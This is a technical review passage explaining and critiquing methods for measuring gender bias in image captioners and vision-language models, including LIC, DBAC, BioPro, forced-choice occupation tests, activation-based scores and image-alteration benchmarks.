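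AdapAtt, which learns which parts of the photograph to use for each word, had a lower error rate than the simpler FC on the original test images (5.5% against 9.7%) but a higher one on the balanced images (15.3% against 12.6%), where it described 26.8% of the women as men. Across all the captioners, error rates averaged 16.7% for women and 7.7% for men.

Standard quality scores didn't reveal the problem. AdapAtt scored slightly higher than FC on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions. Training three captioners to maximise CIDEr raised their error rates on women by an average of 5.1 points. Some of the errors may be in the labels, though, since a human check by Tang and colleagues confirmed only 92% of the "woman" labels and 95% of the "man" labels.

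These captioners are now several generations old, and the newer models that Xiang and colleagues tested had error-rate gaps of less than two points on COCO captions. But a captioner can name every gender correctly and still describe men and women differently in the rest of the sentence.

### Classifiers that guess the hidden gender

One way to detect such differences is to hide the gender word and train a classifier to guess it. The idea comes from work on object recognition, where *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Tianlu Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) trained a classifier to guess a person's gender from only the list of objects in a COCO photograph. With equal numbers of men and women, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 67.7% of the time, so the human object labels "leak" gender. The "leakage" column in *Women Wearing Lipstick* has a different meaning.

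They then trained a classifier on the output of an object-recognition model, and it was right 70.5% of the time. For a fair comparison, they introduced random mistakes into the human labels until these were as inaccurate as the model's output, which lowered their leakage to 60.5%. The difference, 9.9 points, is their measure of bias amplification:

amplification = leakage from the model's output − leakage from equally inaccurate human labels

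When Wang and colleagues balanced the training data so that each object appeared about equally often with men and women, amplification was 10.4 points, no lower than before. They suspect that the unlabelled clues mentioned earlier are the cause. For example, if children appear more often with women and also with cooking, a model may link women with cooking even when the cooking labels are balanced.

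Part of the difference, however, could come from the classifiers' inputs. The classifier for human labels received only yes or no for each object, while the one for the model received numerical scores, which contain more information. Wang and colleagues treat each leakage figure as a lower bound, because a better classifier might find clues that theirs missed.

### LIC step by step

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, adapted the method to whole sentences. Their measure, LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning), works as follows:

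1. Replace every gender word in the human captions and the captioner's captions with the same marker.
2. In the human captions, replace any word that the captioner never uses with an "unknown" marker. People use more varied words, which would otherwise give the classifier extra clues.
3. Train one classifier to guess gender from the human captions and another to guess it from the captioner's.
4. For each test caption, record the classifier's confidence if its guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.
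5. Average the results for each set of captions and subtract.

LIC = average for the captioner's captions − average for the human captions

A positive value means that the captioner amplifies bias. Here is an example with made-up confidences for four photographs:

| Photograph | Human caption: guess | Points | Captioner's caption: guess | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with an umbrella | Woman, 0.60 | 0.60 | Woman, 0.80 | 0.80 |
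| Man with an umbrella | Woman, 0.55 | 0 | Woman, 0.70 | 0 |
| Man on a skateboard | Man, 0.70 | 0.70 | Man, 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Woman in a kitchen | Woman, 0.60 | 0.60 | Woman, 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average | | 0.475 | | 0.600 |

LIC is 0.600 − 0.475 = 0.125, or 12.5 on the 100-point scale that Hirota and colleagues use. Both classifiers guess the gender of the same three people correctly, so the difference comes entirely from their confidence.

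These are some of the published results, with the error rate for comparison:

| Captioner | Error rate (%) | Human captions | Captioner's captions | LIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 14.3 | 39.5 | 43.2 | 3.7 |
| Transformer | 3.6 | 39.7 | 48.4 | 8.7 |
| OSCAR | 1.4 | 39.3 | 48.5 | 9.2 |
| NIC+ | 12.9 | 39.5 | 46.7 | 7.2 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 7.7 | 39.5 | 51.3 | 11.8 |

OSCAR made the fewest gender errors but had one of the highest LIC values. NIC+ is NIC with extra training on images of men and women. Equalizer, a method designed to reduce gender bias, reduced NIC+'s error rate from 12.9% to 7.7% but worsened its LIC, which rose from 7.2 to 11.8, the highest of the nine captioners in the study.

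The exact values are less reliable than this comparison. With three different text encoders in the classifier, NIC's LIC was 3.7, 1.9 and −0.8, so even its sign depends on the encoder. Hirota and colleagues call the measure robust because NIC always had the lowest value and Equalizer the highest. When they retrained the captioners for a later paper, OSCAR's LIC was 2.4 instead of 9.2. Equalizer's effect was similar in both papers, though, an increase of 4.6 points in the first and 5.4 in the second.

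### LIC and the Gender Score compared

LIC and masked gender estimation both hide the gender word, but LIC also requires human captions, gender labels for the photographs, and trained classifiers. Hirota and colleagues trained each classifier ten times to average out random variation. The Gender Score requires neither training nor gender labels, and it can score a single caption, whereas LIC measures a whole set.

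LIC is more closely tied to the captioner under audit than Sabir and Padró's method is. It trains a classifier on that captioner's captions and compares the classifier's predictions with the person's labelled gender. Sabir and Padró use GPT-2 and SBERT, whose associations are the same for every captioner.

A high LIC means that the non-gendered words in the model's captions reveal gender more than those in human-written captions do, whereas a high Gender Score for "woman" means that the caption with "woman" is probable as text, similar to the image label, or both, regardless of who is in the photograph.

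A high LIC isn't necessarily a fault, either. If a captioner mentioned dresses and neckties more often than people do, and was right every time, its captions would reveal more about gender and its LIC would rise. Hirota and colleagues also report weak trends for LIC to rise with caption quality and fall with vocabulary size. Each explains about 15% of the variation in LIC among nine captioners.

### Hiding the object, the person or both

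To find out where the bias comes from, Hirota and colleagues removed parts of the photographs and had two captioners describe what was left. They hid the object most strongly correlated with gender, the person, or both. A classifier with no information would be right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, so they treat a score of 25 as unbiased:

| Hidden | SAT: score | SAT: above 25 | OSCAR: score | OSCAR: above 25 |
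|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 19.4 | 48.5 | 23.5 |
| Object | 42.9 | 17.9 | 46.2 | 21.2 |
| Person | 39.1 | 14.1 | 39.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 37.2 | 12.2 | 39.0 | 14.0 |

Hiding the object removed 8% of SAT's excess over 25 and 10% of OSCAR's, while hiding the person removed 27% and 37%. Even with both hidden, about 60% of the excess remained. Hirota and colleagues conclude that objects contribute little to the bias and that the language model inside the captioner is a major source of it.

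The conclusion about the language model doesn't follow from these numbers. The classifier has to guess the gender of the person in each photograph. If a captioner received no information about that person, its language habits couldn't make its captions match the person's gender. It might mention skateboards often, but it would do so equally for men and women. Some information must therefore have come from the image, though the language model may have strengthened its effect. The scene and all the other objects were still visible, and for SAT the researchers covered only the person's shape, which can leave a recognisable outline.

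A later experiment suggests that the person's outline matters. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) hid people from the captioner BLIP in several ways. LIC was 11.3 on the original photographs and 10.8 when they covered the person's exact shape. It fell to 0.1 when they covered the whole rectangle around the person, which also hides the outline and anything the person is holding or standing next to.

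The threshold of 25 may also be too low. A classifier that learned nothing useful but had an average confidence of 0.75 would score 37.5, slightly above SAT's result with the person and object hidden. Training the classifier on randomly shuffled gender labels would show the real chance level. Human captions of the original photographs scored about 39, so the captions SAT and OSCAR wrote with both hidden revealed no more about gender than the human ones did.

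Hiding an object has only a small effect in this experiment, so most of the difference between captions of men and women comes from other sources, such as the person's appearance. This is a concern for the Gender Score, which is built on objects and takes appearance into account only through the caption's wording.

However, LIC hides the words "man" and "woman", so the experiment doesn't show that objects have little effect on the choice between them. The experiment also removed only one type of object per photograph, while the visual context can include up to nine labels. A direct test of the Gender Score's premise would hide the umbrella and count how many captions change from "woman" to "man" or "person".

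### From context to gender and from gender to context

*Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) distinguishes two directions of bias. In context-to-gender bias, the surroundings influence the gender word, as when a model calls a girl on a skateboard a "boy". In gender-to-context bias, the person's gender influences the rest of the caption, as when a model says a man in a jacket is wearing a "suit".

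This distinction explains the results for Equalizer, which learned to choose the gender word from the part of the image showing the person. In one example, NIC+ produced the caption "a man and a baby elephant standing in the water", while Equalizer produced "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog". Equalizer's caption had the right gender, but it added a bikini and replaced the elephant with a dog.

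Each measure covers only part of the problem:

| Measure | Context to gender | Gender to context |
|---|---|---|
| Gender error rate | Only when the guess is wrong | No |
| Heat-map test | Yes, if the heat map is reliable | No |
| Co-occurrence ratio | Mixed with the other direction | Mixed with the other direction |
| LIC | No | Yes |
| Masked gender estimation | Yes, but in GPT-2 and SBERT | No |
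| Hidden-object tests in VL-BERT | No | Yes |

LIC doesn't measure context-to-gender bias because it discards the captioner's gender words. A captioner that called every woman on a skateboard a man would have an LIC of zero if the rest of its captions matched the human ones. The error rate misses correct guesses made from context, as Hirota and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix to their 2023 paper.

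That paper also introduces LIBRA, a program that rewrites a captioner's output to reduce both kinds of bias. The researchers made captions more stereotyped, for example by swapping gender words to match the context, then trained LIBRA to restore the originals using the photograph. LIBRA lowered LIC for all nine captioners and the error rate for seven.

The error rate rose for the other two, OSCAR and GRIT. In one case, OSCAR had written "man" for a skateboarder who wasn't visible enough to identify, and LIBRA changed this to "girl". The skateboarder was labelled male, so OSCAR's caption counted as correct and LIBRA's as an error. Neither caption had much visual support, and OSCAR may have been right only because most skateboarders in COCO are men.

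### Measuring the direction of amplification

Nair and colleagues combined the two ideas in a measure called DBAC (Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning). For gender-to-context bias, a classifier guesses gender from captions with the gender words hidden, as in LIC. They then multiply its accuracy by the frequency of the object and divide by the frequency of the gender:

strength = accuracy × P(object) / P(gender)

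DBAC = (strength in the captioner's captions − strength in human captions) / (sum of the two)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means amplification. For context-to-gender bias, the object words are hidden instead, and the classifier guesses the object.

DBAC was tested on human captions in which each object appeared equally often with each gender, but the verbs did not. In the umbrella captions, one gender had 30 captions with "hold" and 20 with "walk", and the other had the reverse. Further versions used more uneven splits, up to 45 and 5. Measures based only on objects and gender showed no bias in any version. The accuracy of DBAC's classifier rose from 0.64 to 0.89 as the imbalance grew, close to the 0.60 to 0.90 achievable from the verb alone. An audit that only counts how often umbrellas appear with each gender would miss this difference in what men and women are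 described as doing.

DBAC mixes how much captions reveal about gender with how often they mention objects. Suppose the genders are equally represented, people mention umbrellas in 10% of their captions, and the classifier guesses gender from those captions with an accuracy of 0.60. The strength for human captions is 0.60 × 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.120. If a captioner mentions umbrellas in 8% of its captions and the accuracy is 0.70, its strength is 0.112. DBAC is then −0.03, which indicates less bias, even though gender is easier to guess from the captioner's words.

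This may help explain why published results conflict. DBAC found that all 13 captioners reduced gender-to-context bias, with values between −0.09 and −0.76. Eight of them were also in the 2022 LIC study, which found that all eight amplified bias. For context-to-gender bias, DBAC found amplification in eight of the 13, with the highest value, 0.27, for NIC. LLaVA and Florence, two of the newer models, had negative values in both directions, but they were not trained on COCO's captions, so their values show a difference from COCO rather than amplification.

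The experiment with hidden people gives better support for DBAC's context-to-gender score. As Nair and colleagues hid more of each person, BLIP had to rely more on the surroundings, and the score rose from 0.10 to 0.17, 0.29 and 0.33. Two older directional measures also rose, but only DBAC rose steadily when the researchers studied race as well. LIC measures the opposite direction, from gender to context. Hiding a person should make the rest of the caption reveal less about their gender, so LIC should fall, though the researchers count its drop to nearly zero as a failure.

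Nair and colleagues also report that DBAC varies 70% to 84% less than LIC when the text encoder changes. They measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the average, which can become very large when the average is near zero. LIC can be close to zero, so this comparison probably exaggerates LIC's instability.

Some recent audits count specific kinds of words instead. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) compares model-written captions for men and women in a large collection of web images. Crime-related words were rare overall but nearly three times as common in captions for men as in captions for women. The paper notes that bias in the data is hard to separate from bias added by the captioning model. LIC and DBAC address this by using human captions of the same photographs as a baseline.

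### Gender words for people whose gender is unclear

An error rate that counts "person" as correct doesn't measure whether a captioner uses neutral words when it should. To test this, *BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides COCO photographs into 3,410 in which the person's gender is unclear, for example because they are partly hidden or facing away, and 10,780 in which it is clear. The bias rate is the share of captions that contain a gender word. It should be low for the unclear photographs and close to the original model's rate for the clear ones.

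To combine the two, they use the formula

composite = √(unclear rate² + (clear rate − original clear rate)²)

They tested two versions of LLaVA on half of the photographs, with various methods for reducing bias. BioPro, their own method, removes gender-related information from the model's internal representation when the gender seems unclear. The table gives rates in percent:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5: unclear | Clear | Composite | LLaVA-NeXT: unclear | Clear | Composite |
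|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 80.3 | 36.2 | 15.9 | 72.6 | 15.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 16.3 | 54.9 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 38.7 | 34.6 |
| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 | 64.9 | 69.0 | 93.4 | 72.1 |
| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 25.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 | 14.9 |

LLaVA-1.5 named a gender for more than a third of the people whose gender was unclear. When instructed not to, it did so less than half as often, but it also left many gender words out of captions for photographs where gender was clear. The table shows results for the more effective of two prompts with this instruction.

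LIBRA had improved both LIC and the error rate for most older captioners, but it made the problem much worse, raising the unclear rate with LLaVA-NeXT from 15.9% to 69.0%. LIBRA's training captions contained gender words, so it may have learned to add one whether or not the photograph supported it.

BioPro has the best composite for both models, but the improvement for LLaVA-NeXT is small. The rate fell by 3.6 points for unclear photographs and by 8.5 points for clear ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much it matters to name a visible gender. The composite gives unclear and clear photographs equal weight.

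The bias rates also don't distinguish "man" from "woman". A caption that calls a clearly visible woman a man counts the same as a correct one, and the unclear rate doesn't show which gender the model assumed. Counting male and female words separately for each object in the unclear photographs would show, for example, whether the model tends to write "woman" for people hidden behind umbrellas. The masked umbrella caption addresses the same question, but this count would use the audited model's own captions as evidence.

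## Forced answers, internal activations and altered images

Auditors can also show a model images that don't reveal the person's gender and compare its forced answers with its free descriptions. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) did this with more than 800 images, then searched the models' internal activations for gender associations that didn't appear in the answers.

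### Ambiguous figures and a forced choice

The images show faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, such as a firefighter in full gear. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated them, and one person checked every image and discarded any with visible signs of gender. Four open models with seven or eight billion parameters received two prompts. The open-ended prompt was "Describe what this person is doing". The forced prompt was "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?", with an instruction to answer in one word.

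The two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 gave neutral descriptions almost every time. LLaVA sometimes named a gender, usually male, as it did for 80% of the delivery drivers. The forced prompt gave very different results. This table shows the percentage of "male" answers for ten of the occupations:

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce (%) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
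| Firefighter | 5.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7.0 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Florist | 66.0 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Librarian | 84.9 | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Cleaner | 86.4 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93.2 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

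Most librarians, cleaners, hairdressers and babysitters in the United States are women, but all four models answered "male" for most images of these occupations. No occupation with a male majority got mostly "female" answers. When Qwen2-VL had to list visual cues before guessing, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, then answered "male" for the florist.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that neutral descriptions hide a bias that appears when a model has to choose a gender. LLaVA's results for hairdressers don't fully fit this conclusion. In open descriptions, it called 27% of them female and 8% male, but 97% of its forced answers were "male". The forced prompt reversed the lean in the open descriptions rather than just exposing it.

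The answers also depend on more than the occupation. All four models answered "male" more often for hairdressers than for pilots, which stereotypes about the two jobs would not predict. Details of the generated figures, such as their build, may have made some look more male than others. Asking a group of people the same forced question about the same images would show whether some figures do look more male.

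The order of the words could also matter, since the published prompts always put "male" before "female". In *GenderBias-VL*, where models choose between two occupations, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B changed by about 96 points when the options were swapped, because it almost always chose by position. Order can't explain all of Marin-Llobet and colleagues' results, since all four models answered "female" for most makeup artists. Reversing the order for half the images would show how much it contributes. They also asked the forced question without an image, which would reveal any general preference for "male", but they don't report the answers.

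### Reading gender from image tokens

A vision-language model of this kind divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a visual token. The tokens pass through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. Marin-Llobet and colleagues measure their gender association with LALS, the Latent Association Leaning Score, in four steps:

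1. Compute the audited model's own embeddings for a list of female words, such as "woman" and "she", and an equally long list of male words.
2. Take a visual token's activations at one layer and convert them to the same embedding space, using an existing method called LatentLens.
3. Find the 20 words with the highest cosine similarity to the token.
4. Count each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, and average the results.

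As a formula, for token t at layer ℓ, with k nearest words and g = +1 or −1 for each word,

LALS(t, ℓ) = (sum of g over the k nearest words) / k

If 14 of the 20 nearest words are female and 6 are male, the token's score is (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.4. An image's score is the average over the 5% of tokens with the strongest scores in either direction. A negative score means a male association.

Several checks support the measure. In a kitchen scene, LALS was close to zero with nobody present, leaned male with a man present and leaned female with a woman present. When both were present, the patches showing each person leaned toward that person's gender. Ten images without people scored an average of 0.001. Randomly reassigning the labels "male" and "female" to the words removed 98% of the signal. Changing the number of nearest words to 10 or 50 made little difference. The published list has only 42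 words, so the test with 50 must have used a longer one.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared LALS with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. They trained the probe on 200 images of people whose gender was visible, and at one layer it was right 97% of the time. On the ambiguous images, its estimates correlated with LALS at 0.52, so each measure accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other. The reported p-value of 0.003 implies that the comparison used only about 30 images, which would put the true correlation roughly between 0.2 and 0.7.

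LALS and the gender-object distance both measure cosine similarity to gender words, but the gender-object distance uses embeddings from outside the captioner. LALS uses the audited model's activations for the image, which also reflect clothing and posture that no object label describes.

LALS also avoids the problems with ratios of small or negative cosines. It uses cosines only to rank words, so the score always stays between −1 and 1 and does not change if the same amount is added to every cosine. However, it ignores how much closer one word is than another. It still has the general limits of cosine similarity, and it depends on the LatentLens conversion, whose influence Marin-Llobet and colleagues have not tested.

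The scenes without people raise a question about the Gender Score's assumption that objects carry gender associations by themselves. The kitchen had almost no gender association, as measured by LALS, until a person appeared in it. Ten images are too few to show whether the assumption holds, but the same test would be easy to run on photographs of umbrellas, lipsticks and skateboards with no people in them.

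### From the middle layers to the answer

For nurses and makeup artists, LALS leaned female and most forced answers were "female". For florists, hairdressers, babysitters and preschool teachers, LALS leaned female in the middle layers, but this signal fell sharply toward the last layer, and most forced answers were "male". For firefighters and construction workers, the male signal lasted through the last layer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the late layers as an asymmetric filter that suppresses female associations and lets male ones through.

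A simpler explanation than a selective filter is that the late layers shifted every image toward "male" by a similar amount. Female scores would then fall toward zero and male scores would become more extreme, which is roughly what happened. Also, in models of this type, the position that produces the answer takes in information from the visual tokens at earlier layers, so a change to those tokens in the final layer comes too late to affect the answer.

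Instruction training alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the female signal also fell, though less sharply, in a version of Qwen2-VL without that training.

To test whether the middle layers influence the answer, the researchers removed a gender direction from the visual tokens at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL. They computed this direction from the difference between the average female and male word embeddings. "Female" answers fell from 13 to 6 out of 20 for nurses, from 12 to 8 for preschool teachers, from 10 to 8 for librarians and from 9 to 6 for pilots. The researchers did not repeat the test with a random direction, so some of the smaller changes could come from disturbing the model.

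A second experiment did include that control. Adding a female direction to the middle layers raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100% across three occupations, while adding a random direction of the same size changed it by only a few points. The middle layers can therefore determine the answer, but such a large change doesn't show how much the model normally relies on them.

Clothing colour also affected the internal associations. Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed only the colour of one clothing item in each image. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs produced more than twice as strong a female signal for nurses than blue scrubs did. An audit based on object labels would record "hat" in both versions and miss the difference.

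### Replacing activations layer by layer

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, try to locate the layers that matter most. (The lead author is Zhipeng Zhao, not Jieyu or Dora Zhao.) For a photograph of a female doctor, they ask the model "Is there a female doctor in the photo?" and save its activations. They then ask about a male doctor, and repeat that question after replacing the activations at one layer with a blend of 40% from the "female" question and 60% from the "male" one. The more this shifts the answer toward the one for "female", the more sensitive the layer is.

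total effect = "yes" score for the wrong gender − "yes" score for the right gender

indirect effect = "yes" score for the wrong gender − the same score with the blended layer

contribution of the layer = indirect effect / total effect

Suppose the score is 0.80 for "female doctor", 0.50 for "male doctor" and 0.62 for "male doctor" with the blend. The total effect is −0.30 and the indirect effect is −0.12, so the layer contributes 40% of the total effect.

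Zhao and colleagues tested eight models on photographs from COCO and from FACET, a collection annotated with occupation and perceived gender. They conclude that the language model's layers are the most sensitive. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on FACET, the contribution rose from 33% at the first language layer to 65% at the last, while it stayed near 34% in the vision layers. On COCO the difference was small, with contributions of 24% to 28% in the language layers and about 24% in the vision layers.

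The pattern also changed with the prompt. InstructBLIP-7B's vision layers contributed almost nothing when the question mentioned an occupation, but had slightly larger effects than the language layers when it mentioned only skin and hair. A map of sensitive layers made with one kind of question may therefore not apply to others.

It is also doubtful that the map shows bias. If the photograph shows a female doctor, a model should be less likely to answer "yes" to the question about a male doctor. A large total effect can simply mean that the model recognises gender well, and the layers that contribute most may help it answer correctly. None of the three quantities compares errors on men with errors on women.

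In a further experiment, the researchers intervened on six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B by shrinking some of each layer's weights to 70% of their value. If the map identified the source of the bias, intervening on the most sensitive layers should have removed the most bias:

| Layer | Indirect effect | Bias removed, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| First language layer | −0.0384 | 0.043 |
| Middle language layer | −0.0685 | 0.003 |
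| Last language layer | −0.0755 | 0.182 |
| First vision layer | −0.0390 | 0.183 |
| Middle vision layer | −0.0404 | 0.160 |
| Last vision layer | −0.0400 | 0.161 |

Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.33 between a layer's indirect effect and the amount of bias removed there, and conclude that their method does not identify good places to intervene. The six pairs in the table give a weaker correlation of about 0.18. Because all the indirect effects are negative, a positive correlation means that layers with stronger effects had slightly less bias removed. Six layers are too few to establish a relationship in either direction.

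It is also unclear what "bias removed" means. The paper defines its bias score as the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, so an increase should mean more errors, but the paper counts an increase as an improvement. Zhao and colleagues also warn that shrinking the vision layers may have damaged the model's ability to process images instead of reducing bias.

### Gender cues throughout the image

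Internal measures don't easily separate gender from the things that tend to accompany it. In a preliminary test, Marin-Llobet and colleagues searched a small gallery for the images closest to each ambiguous figure. For florists, 70% to 80% of the matches showed women. But the women in the gallery were indoors in service settings, while the men were outdoors doing physical work, so the images may have matched on setting rather than gender.

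Meister, Zhao and colleagues, in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, measured how widespread such cues are in COCO. They trained classifiers to predict gender labels from altered or partial versions of the photographs. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher "female" score to a randomly chosen image labelled female than to a randomly chosen image labelled male. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

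| What the classifier receives | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4 |
| Photograph with the person's exact shape covered | 79.6 |
| List of the objects in the photograph | 75.4 |
| The person's outline only | 74.8 |
| Photograph with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 |
| The person's pose only | 58.0 |
| Average colour of the photograph | 58.0 |

Even the average amounts of red, green and blue in an image contain some information about gender. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while many of women are close-ups. On average, women take up 18% of the image area and men 13%. These differences help explain why covering people in the LIC experiments described earlier left so much gender information in the captions.

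The result for object lists supports one premise of the Gender Score, that objects carry information about gender. A classifier that received only ten randomly chosen object types still had an AUC of 58.0%, so the information doesn't depend on a few obvious objects. But Meister and colleagues question what such predictions mean. They suggest that a model's output may be "the gender expression of the person most likely to be holding an umbrella".

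### Small alterations and large percentages

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, studied how much these cues affect published bias scores. They used four collections of photographs with gender labels (COCO, FACET, MIAP and PHASE). In all four, a classifier predicted gender from the detected objects alone with 71% to 81% accuracy on balanced data.

They measured bias in two ways. Models that write text answered questions such as "Is this person selfish?" with "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and the score was

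YGap = rate of "Yes" for men − rate of "Yes" for women

For versions of CLIP, they used a retrieval test like VisoGender's and measured how far the top 1,000 results departed from equal numbers of men and women. They then altered the images by blacking out objects, blurring the background, or shifting the colours or brightness, and calculated

sensitivity = 100 × |original score − score on altered images| / |original score|

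Hirota and colleagues report that masking just 10% of the objects or lightly blurring the background changed the scores by up to 175% in models that write text and 43% in versions of CLIP. Both maximums come from blurring. Masking 10% of the objects changed the scores by at most 49% and 22%. These are some of the largest changes in YGap, with the scores in percentage points:

| Alteration | Model and photographs | Original | Altered | Sensitivity |
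|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light background blur | mPLUG-Owl3, COCO | −0.92 | −2.53 | 175% |
| Light background blur | LLaVA-OneVision, COCO | −1.13 | −3.01 | 166% |
| 10% of objects masked | InternVL-2.5, MIAP | 0.83 | 0.42 | 49% |
| 10% of objects masked | Qwen2-VL, FACET | 0.65 | 0.92 | 41% |

The percentages are large mainly because the original scores are tiny. A sensitivity of 175% represents a change of only 1.6 points in how often the model answers "Yes". This is the same problem with small denominators as in CounterBias. Hirota and colleagues reduced it by excluding original scores below half a point.

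Small changes can still affect how models rank. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased when researchers masked more objects. Differences between models were often no larger than the changes caused by altering the photographs, so the ranking was unreliable.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that current scores often reflect objects and backgrounds rather than gender bias. The direction of the changes supports this for objects but not for backgrounds. Masking 10% of the objects lowered CLIP's average skew in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, as expected if objects contribute to it. Lightly blurring the background raised the skew in all 20, but it should have lowered the skew if the background had been producing the measured bias. With less detail around the person, the models may have relied more on the person's appearance, so the original backgrounds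 may have hidden some of the bias.

Damage to the image could also account for some of the changes, since black patches and blurred surroundings are unusual in photographs. The brightness changes had little effect, but they are a weak control because they were much milder. A better control would be to black out equally large parts of the background that contain no objects.

### Signal in one audit, noise in another

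Benchmark designers such as Hirota and colleagues treat links between gender and objects as noise because they want to isolate the effect of a person's gender on a model's output. The Gender Score uses the same links as its signal, which is also reasonable because it addresses a different question.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model calls women "unkind" more often than men. If the photographs of women contain more umbrellas, the model might be reacting to the gloomy weather, and the auditor needs to rule that out. But if the question is whether a captioner writes "woman" because it detects an umbrella, the audit should measure the link between umbrellas and the word "woman", and balancing or hiding the umbrellas would remove the evidence for it.

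Object-based audits have their own confounding problem, though. In COCO, Meister and colleagues found that their classifiers associated city backgrounds with women and athletic scenes with men. Umbrellas are common on city streets, so a captioner that writes "woman" for people with umbrellas may be responding to the street. The Gender Score can't separate the umbrella's influence from the street's because its only inputs are the word "umbrella" and the caption. It could link umbrellas to the same gender as the captioner does even if the umbrella had no influence on the caption.

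Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of such cues, because many of them are hard to label and balance. They recommend publishing each bias score together with its sensitivity to altered images, or combining the two:

combined score = bias × (1 + α × sensitivity)

Here α sets the weight given to stability. In their example, a model with a YGap of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10% is "more reliably unbiased" than one with a YGap of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50%. With α = 1, however, the formula gives 0.055 for the stable model and 0.045 for the unstable one, which reverses that judgement. The stable model scores better only if α is above 2.

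Publishing both the original and altered scores would be clearer and would avoid dividing by numbers near zero. Users of the Gender Score could do the same by removing a tenth of the object labels at random, recalculating the ratio toward men, and reporting both values.

### Pairs of images that differ in gender

Like CounterBias, *GenderBias-VL* controls for objects and backgrounds by comparing two versions of the same image, but it uses generated images. One program creates a picture of, say, a female chief executive, and a second edits it with the instruction "turn her into a male". Filters remove images that don't show exactly one person or in which CLIP doesn't recognise the intended gender.

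The model under test then has to choose between two similar occupations, one with mostly male workers in US labour statistics and one with mostly female workers. For the chief executive, the other option might be "executive secretary". The benchmark has 34,581 pairs of questions about 177 occupations. For each occupation, the bias is

bias = average P(correct occupation) for the male version − the same average for the female version

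and for a pair of occupations it is

pair bias = 0.5 × (bias of the male-dominated occupation − bias of the female-dominated one)

Suppose a model gives "chief executive" a probability of 0.80 for the male version of an executive's picture and 0.70 for the female version. It gives "executive secretary" a probability of 0.60 for the male version of a secretary's picture and 0.75 for the female version. The two biases are 0.10 and −0.15, and the pair bias is 0.125.

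In the 2024 version of the study, changing the gender shifted the probability of the correct occupation by an average of 3.1 points across 15 open models. The largest shift for any pair was about 37 points, for dentists and dental hygienists. The correlation between an occupation's bias and its actual gender balance averaged 0.68 across the models. The version published in December 2025 covers 19 open models.

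A low bias score on this benchmark is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. Kosmos-2 had a bias of 0.2 points, but it chose the correct occupation 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. A model that doesn't use the image can't be affected by the gender of the person in it. The paper reports that more capable models are more biased, which may be partly because they make more use of the image.

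The pairs also control for less than they appear to. An instruction to turn a woman into a man can change hair and clothing as well as the face, and may alter the background. The CLIP filter tends to keep images of people who look typical of their gender. Hirota and colleagues avoided generative editing because editing programs have biases of their own and can change several features at once.

Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, restrict the edit further by changing only the face in real photographs. A change in the model's answer is then easier to attribute to the face, but the original clothes and body can still suggest the other gender, so the result may understate how differently a model would respond to an actual man and an actual woman in the same scene.
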